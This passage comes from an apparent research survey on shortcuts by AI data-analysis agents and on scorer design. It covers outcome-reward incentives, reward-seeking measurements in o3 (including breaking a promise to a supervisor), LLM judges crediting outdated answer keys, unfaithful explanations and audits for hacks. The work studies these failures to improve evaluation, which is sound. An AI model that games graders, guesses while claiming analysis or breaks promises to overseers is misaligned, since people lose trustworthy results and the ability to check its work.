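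E[guess] = g

E[analysis] = s × p

In Zhang and Li's experiment, the Claude Code agents' accuracy was g = 0.83 without the data and p = 0.95 with it. If agents finish 85% of their analyses, guessing scores 0.83 and analysis scores 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81. Analysis would score higher only if agents finished more than 87% of the time.

Suppose that in one training question out of ten, the data contradict the familiar answer. Guessing then earns 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.75, while analysis still earns 0.81. A fairly small share of surprising tables would therefore reverse the incentive, even if the reward does not depend on the method.

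The numbers are illustrative. An agent can also try the analysis first and guess if that fails. Ren and colleagues saw this in science problems, where one model wrote that it would "bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate answer. Weaker models were also more likely to take shortcuts when they couldn't solve a problem, as the calculation predicts for a low p.

Training can also reduce the variety of methods a model tries. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded according to how well its research ideas worked when run. Late in training, 119 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two simple ones that reliably earned some reward. The average reward rose, but the best results didn't improve. One hypothesis in the paper is that more complex ideas more often failed to run, which corresponds to a low s in the calculation.

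### A bound on training by outcomes

*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation. Let C be the reasoning that a question requires, S an easier cue that predicts the answer in training, and R the reward. The two main assumptions are that C gives no further information about R on the training questions once S is known, and that S is much easier to learn than C.

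In kiosk terms, every training question is about hot soup, and the table always confirms that people buy more of it in January. The season is then enough to earn the full reward. Chen and colleagues conclude that training tends towards an internal representation Z that carries no information about the reasoning beyond what the cue already provides:

I(Z; C | S) = 0

A second result concerns new questions. Let η be the share of them for which the cue still works, and δ the smallest average loss on the others. The expected loss is then at least

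(1 − η) × δ

If the season gives the right answer to 90% of new questions and the average loss on the rest is at least 0.8, the overall loss is at least 0.08. Adding questions about soup wouldn't change this, no matter how many, but adding questions about the ice cream at the skating rink could.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption, that the cue predicts the reward perfectly. If it does, a model can't learn from the training data that the reasoning matters. Real training sets contain exceptions, and the bound applies only to a model that already relies on the cue. The result explains how a shortcut can survive training, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

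Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 472 mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They compared models trained on final answers with models trained on the correctness of each step.

| Model | Reward | Standard rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Final answer | 68.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Each step | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Final answer | 79.2% | 43.6% |
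| Qwen2.5-7B | Each step | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Final answer | 46.4% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Each step | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The two kinds of training gave similar results under the standard rules but very different results under the altered rules. The comparison doesn't include the models before either kind of training, so rewarding answers may have created the weakness or may just have failed to remove an existing one. The models are also far smaller than those that run today's agents.

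Rewarding each step might work less well for data analysis. Chen and colleagues assume that a model using a shortcut can't produce valid intermediate steps, but the steps in the acupuncture run looked valid even though the counts in them came from memory.

### Models that aim at the grader

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward and provide that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program with no concept of reward is still reward hacking if it steers a boat in circles to collect points. A model that could rig its tests but refrains because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves well. BaitBench measures reward hacking, so its results don't show whether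 the agents took a grader into account.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards a feature f, such as a certain coding style, while another authority D, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. The second set reverses the two preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the work, define the grader gap as

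rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here rate_f is how often the model shows the feature, and the brackets give the preferences of the grader G and the authority D, as stated in the documents. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Across 14 coding tests, the gap also tended to grow during training, though not equally in all.

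vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but did not find the effect. This suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

Training on varied tasks may favor reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader rewards. This can earn reward in every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind earns reward only there. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common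 during training. They checked the framework on real training runs, but it covers model traits in general.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on shortcuts in tabular analysis. Prasad and colleagues used tables but did not vary the training. Chen and colleagues varied the reward but tested mathematics, and the o3 experiments involved coding and honesty. The closest evidence is the training experiment in HiL-Bench, which concerned requests for human input. A corresponding experiment on remembered answers would train two copies of a model on the same table questions, one with the original data and one with some tables altered to contradict the familiar answer. It would then compare how often each copy follows the data in new tables.

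## How answer keys and LLM judges score shortcuts

Whether a shortcut earns credit depends on what the scorer checks. An answer-key scorer checks only the final answer, so a remembered figure, a lucky guess and a result based on an unchecked assumption all earn full marks if they match the key, while a careful analysis that ends in a copying error earns none. A held-out table like BaitBench's can expose a program that exploits quirks of the public data, but it doesn't help with questions that have one fixed answer.

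An LLM judge that reads the trajectory can detect files the agent never opened, figures it typed from memory and questions it never asked. But the judge usually has the same answer key, and a single run isn't enough to prove that the answer depended on the data.

### What a judge misses without the steps

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much worse a judge does when it can't see the agent's steps. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk, inserted one fault into each, and showed a judge both versions. The task isn't data analysis, but one type of fault resembles a skipped approval, because the agent issues a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's final reply was identical in the two versions.

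A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct runs they came from just as often, because the request and reply were the same in both. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the rate for correct runs from the rate for faulty runs, which gives zero.

The same model, Qwen2.5 14B, did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one, flagging all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. However, it often overlooked false statements in the reply. Mohammadi had inserted four invented promises to customers, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three in only one of 42 cases. A judge like this might notice that an agent never asked for approval, yet miss a summary that falsely claims the approval was given. An 8B model given the same steps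 and instructions flagged all the correct runs as faulty.

### Credit for answers that the data no longer support

Zhang and Li tested the scorers on the same edited data as the agents. Every scorer used the original answer key, as it normally would. After the evidence for the answer was removed, the benchmark still gave the Claude Code agents 77% of the available credit. On the PECAM1 question, even the three runs that flagged the missing evidence got full marks.

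For reversed evidence, Zhang and Li define the flip AUC. Take one run r⁺ that follows the flipped data and one run r⁻ that does not, and let M be the score each receives:

flip AUC = Pr[M(r⁺) > M(r⁻)] + ½ Pr[M(r⁺) = M(r⁻)]

A good scorer should have a flip AUC close to 1, and one that can't tell the runs apart gets 0.5. Suppose someone edits the kiosk's table so that ice cream sells best in July, but the answer key still lists January. Two runs answer July, and a judge gives them 3 and 7 out of 10. Two others answer January and get 7 and 9. Of the four possible pairs of a July run and a January run, the July run scores lower in three and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the flip AUC is 0.5/4, or 0.125.

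The real flip AUCs were about as low, at 0.11 for the official score, 0.12 for a Claude Opus 5.5 judge and 0.10 for a GPT-5.6-Sol judge. The official score's AUC is above zero only because runs that pick a third option tie with runs that follow the data, since both score zero.

The judges' scores were based on more information than the official score. The judges read the question, a shortened trajectory and the final answer, which often included the agent's statement that evidence was missing. The Opus judge also rated whether the agent's own results supported its answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, this rating changed by 0.49 on average after a withdrawal, but the overall score changed by only 0.25. The judge evidently took the missing evidence into account but still gave credit for matching the key.

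In one case, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene TMPRSS2. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the gene was absent, called its answer a low-confidence extrapolation that drew on prior knowledge, and chose the option that matched the answer key. The answer earned full marks on the benchmark and 6 out of 10 from the judge.

A second judge from another company would not have revealed the problem. The two judges' overall scores had a correlation of 0.91, and they agreed perfectly on which answers were correct because both compared the answers with the same outdated key.

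The agents' own reports were more informative, since agents that kept the key's answer after a flip rarely claimed that the data fully supported it. A benchmark could use these reports to select runs for closer inspection. Including them in the score would be risky, because an agent trained on that score could score higher by always claiming full support.

### Changing the options, the judge's prompt or the measure

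Zhang and Li tried three repairs. One was to add an option to every question stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose this option on the original data but chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%.

After flips, the agents chose the new option only 6% of the time, and credit for the old answer fell from 30% to 21%. They were right not to choose it more often, because flipped data do support an answer, but this means the option does little about agents that ignore a reversal. Agents also still reached the keyed answer by elimination in questions about marker genes. If a benchmark contains only unedited data, the option is never correct, so training on the score would teach a model to avoid it.

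Another repair changed the judge's prompt to require low scores for answers that the agent's own executed analysis didn't support, even if they matched the reference. The table compares the scorers on 75 runs per condition, with all scores between 0 and 1.

| Scorer | Average change after a null edit | Average change after withdrawal | Flip AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
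| Opus judge | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| GPT judge | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Opus judge, grounding prompt | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| GPT judge, grounding prompt | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The new prompt reversed the judges' preference and made them only slightly more sensitive to null edits. The judges still gave some credit to answers without evidence. Three agents found that a file contained no patients with deep tooth decay and answered a question about those patients from general knowledge. With the new prompt, the Opus judge gave each of them 3 out of 10, down from 7. The prompt may also fail on a run like the acupuncture one, because code that compares remembered figures technically counts as an executed analysis.

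The remaining repair is for numerical problems in which an edit changes the true answer in a known way. Zhang and Li call an agent transform-consistent if its answer changes in the same way:

a(E_F) ≈ g(a(E))

Here g is the change that the flip makes to the correct answer. In the kiosk table, ice cream sales were 630 portions higher in January than in July. Swapping the two columns makes the difference −630. An agent that misreads a figure and reports 600 before the swap and −600 after it is outside a 3% tolerance both times, so ordinary scoring gives it zero. It is still transform-consistent, whereas an agent that reports 600 both times is not.

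This measure tests only whether an agent uses the data, so an agent that makes the same mistake on both tables can pass. An agent that always answers zero would also pass whenever the edit only reverses a sign. Random variation can also make an agent that uses the data fail. In a problem about natural selection, GPT-5.6-Sol always identified the right part of the genome after the swap, but its estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 on identical data, so it failed the consistency test. Suitable edits are hard to find, and Zhang and Li had one for only four of the ten public problems.

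An outdated key can be useful if agreement with it is treated as evidence of memory. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 examples from well-known datasets but left out every row of one class, then asked it to classify the omitted rows. A method that learns only from the examples can't predict a class it has never seen, and eight standard algorithms scored zero against the original labels. Claude recovered almost all the labels for the iris and breast cancer datasets. This suggests memorisation, although a model might also guess that rows unlike the examples belong to a missing class.

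### Auditing how a model reached its answer

Ren and colleagues studied how often correct answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry rely on what they call a hack, an unacceptable strategy that replaces the step being tested. Their judges never saw the answer key or whether the answer was correct, so this information could not mislead them as it did Zhang and Li's judges.

To calibrate the judges, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, one expert per solution, without knowing how an earlier automatic audit had classified them. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to refine the judges' instructions and kept the other 120 for a final test. The finished panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 decides by majority. No model judges its own solution, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the panel calls it a hack only if the other two both agree that it is.

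The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. On the competition and exam problems combined, the share of correct answers it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These rates are uncertain because the panel agreed with the experts on only 75.4% of the solutions. It found 61% of the hacks that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow from the error rates alone. If p is the true share of hacks, the panel flags

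0.61p + 0.17(1 − p)

At these error rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions. If 10% were hacks, the panel would flag about 21%. But the error rates come from a sample with extra suspicious solutions, and the false-alarm rate must be much lower on textbook problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total. When Ren and colleagues corrected an earlier single-judge audit for how they had drawn the sample, the estimates rose in all three subjects. Undercounting is therefore still more likely than overcounting.

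They also tried to discourage hacks with instructions. In the strictest version, they told models to plan their derivation first, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline if they couldn't solve the problem rigorously. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and clean fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So more than half of the lost accuracy came from answers that the panel considered hacks, and the rest came from clean ones.

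None of these problems came with data files, so the rates can't be applied to table analysis. The closest parallel is in chemistry, where models often recalled a compound and used the measurement in the question only to confirm it, without ruling out other compounds. A data agent could similarly recall a marker gene and open the file only to check that the gene is active. The panel did worst in chemistry, finding 44% of the hacks, compared with 76% in mathematics.

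In table analysis, the trajectory records what the code did, so if an agent claims to have checked a table, a judge can look for the code and its output. In one mathematics solution, by contrast, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The automatic auditor accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867.

A judge must also be given the step that a question is meant to test, because a recalled answer may contain no mistakes to find. When Ren and colleagues used a checker that looked only for faulty steps, it passed 14.7% of the hacks and flagged 53% of the clean solutions. They advise against using their audit where recall is the intended method, so it is hard to apply to ambiguous questions, such as the one about which gene "was used" in a study.

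### Repeating an analysis from its description

Another approach is to check whether someone else can repeat the analysis. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, AIRepr. One model, the analyst, writes a plan in words and then the code. A second model, the inspector, gets the question, the file locations and the plan, but not the code, and writes its own program. The analysis counts as reproducible if both programs give the same values and lead to the same conclusion.

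Zeng and colleagues tested five models on 1,032 tasks from DiscoveryBench, QRData and the statistics question set StatQA. Reproducible analyses were usually more accurate. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step on DiscoveryBench, 39% of its reproducible analyses were correct, against 23% of its other analyses that ran without crashing. Exceptions included o3-mini on QRData, where the figures were 58% and 66%.

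Reproducibility and accuracy may be linked partly because easy questions are simpler both to answer and to repeat. Zeng and colleagues argue that reproducibility itself improves accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. In their regression, having analysts redo irreproducible work raised reproducibility by 12 points but accuracy by only 1.5, which could be due to chance. A narrower comparison of the redone analyses found an accuracy gain of about 4 points.

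A remembered answer could pass this test. Suppose an agent has the acupuncture file but types the patient counts from memory. If its plan says to compare 10 of 43 patients with 2 of 46, the inspector will type in the same numbers and get the same percentages. If the plan says to load the file and count the patients, the inspector will compute the percentages from the data, so the analysis will pass if the agent remembered the counts correctly and fail if it didn't.

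It is better suited to unstated assumptions. In the passenger question, a plan that specifies only finding the median age might lead the analyst to 36.0 and the inspector to 28.0, which would reveal that the order of the steps matters. But if both models make the same assumption, the analysis passes. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the two can be wrong in consistent ways. A human check of 150 cases agreed with the automatic verdict 98.7% of the time, but it tested only whether the results matched and did not establish whether they came from the data.

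### How far to trust a model's stated reasons

Inspectors and judges rely partly on what a model says it did. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested such statements with 20 invented datasets, each with two numerical columns and a simple pattern, such as circles or a checkerboard. Without writing code, Claude Opus 4.6 had to classify new points and state the rule it had used. The researchers then drew the boundary that the stated rule implied.

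The predictions and the stated rule both matched the true pattern in six of the 20 datasets. In four, the predictions were largely right but the rule was wrong, and in the other ten neither matched. The rule was therefore wrong in 14 datasets, but only the four with good predictions clearly show that the model did something other than what it described. In the other ten, the model might have followed the wrong rule it stated. The comparison was made by eye, and the model, unlike an agent, could not run an analysis.

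Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result. They gave 18 models descriptions of single rows from seven tabular datasets, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Other models then had to guess what the first model would answer for a similar row, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

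gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the models, and a model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the answer wrong.

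The two results are compatible because an explanation can help predict a model's answers to similar cases without accurately describing how it classifies a whole table. Neither experiment tested whether a model admits to having remembered an answer. For an agent, the code and its output are better evidence of what happened than the agent's explanation, although they can't show why the agent chose its answer.

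### What to log when a task needs human input

A scorer can't penalise an agent for failing to ask the user a question unless someone recorded that it should have asked. IDA-Bench, for example, saves the conversation, but Li and colleagues found that two agents got the same score even though one consulted the user much more than the other.

In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) found a more direct failure in BFCL, a leaderboard for models that call tools. In two of its four multi-turn categories, a value or tool the model needs is missing for one turn, and the model is supposed to ask for it. The answer key for that turn is empty, so the scoring program skips the turn, and a model that guesses which shares to buy isn't penalized there. The scripted user never answers questions, and a model that asks twice can fail the task.

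Each of these tasks has a twin in which nothing is missing. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to calculate

decision accuracy = ½ (share of complete turns on which the model acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back)

Decision accuracy is the average of how often a model acts on complete turns and how often it holds back on incomplete ones, so a model that always acts or always asks gets 50%. GPT-5.4 got 80.7%, the best of seven models, by acting on 83.4% of the complete turns and holding back on 78.0% of the incomplete ones. But it ranked sixth by official score on the same tasks with missing information. When Liu and Han told it not to ask questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points in three categories, with no detectable change in decision accuracy.

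An agent that holds back may be refusing or giving up rather than asking for clarification, so a benchmark should record the question itself. In one version of Ambig-DS, Stoisser and colleagues let an agent ask one question about how its predictions will be scored, and a language model answers only what the agent literally asked. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) gives a judge a list of the questions the agent should have asked, and the judge rates the trajectory from 1 (skipped clarification) to 5 (complete clarification). *K-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific requests, scores data handling and honesty separately from accuracy. An agent that claims to have analysed data it never opened gets zero for data handling.

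For table analysis, a benchmark could combine these ideas by logging the following:

| Record | What a scorer can check |
|---|---|
| The facts and approvals that only the person can give, with a matching task that supplies them | Whether the agent needed to ask |
| Every question and reply, in order with the code | Whether the agent asked, and whether it waited |
| The first step that depends on the missing input, and the value used there | Whether the agent used the reply |
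| Statements about the person in the final report | Whether the report is true |

Suppose the kiosk's owner charges 3 euros for ice cream, so July's revenue is 930 euros. An agent that guesses the price correctly gives the same answer as one that asks, and the answer key credits both. The log shows the difference, because the guessing agent multiplies by 3 before receiving any message from the owner. If another agent asks, receives the price and still multiplies by 2.50, the log shows that it asked but used the wrong price. A program can check the order of events and the numbers. Matching a freely worded question to a missing fact may need an LLM judge, and so may checking the final report. Mohammadi's results suggest checking the report separately.
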